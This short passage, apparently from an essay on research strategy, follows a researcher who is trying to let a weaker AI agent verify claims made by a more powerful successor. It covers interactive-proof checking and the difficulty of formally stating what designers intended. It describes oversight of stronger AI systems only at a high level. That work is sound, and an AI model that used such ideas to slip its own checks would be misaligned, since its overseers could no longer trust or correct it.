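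Two of her three readers have nothing to suggest. The third, a computer scientist, asks whether she knows about interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a much more powerful prover. If each round of questions catches a false claim at least half the time, ten independent rounds will all miss it less than once in a thousand times. She has never studied interactive proofs, so she was missing a skill. She finds a mentor who knows the subject and meets him weekly for six weeks. A retreat would have been too short, and her facilitator could only have asked her what she meant by "check".

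The new tool solves part of her problem, because the agent can now check any claim that the successor can state formally, such as that a program will halt within a million steps. But she doesn't know how to formally state "this is what my designers would have wanted." She now has the skill she lacked, but this question isn't yet a well-defined problem, so she needs a facilitator after all. She has only about ten weeks of money left, so she should write her next grant application first and include the definitions that failed.
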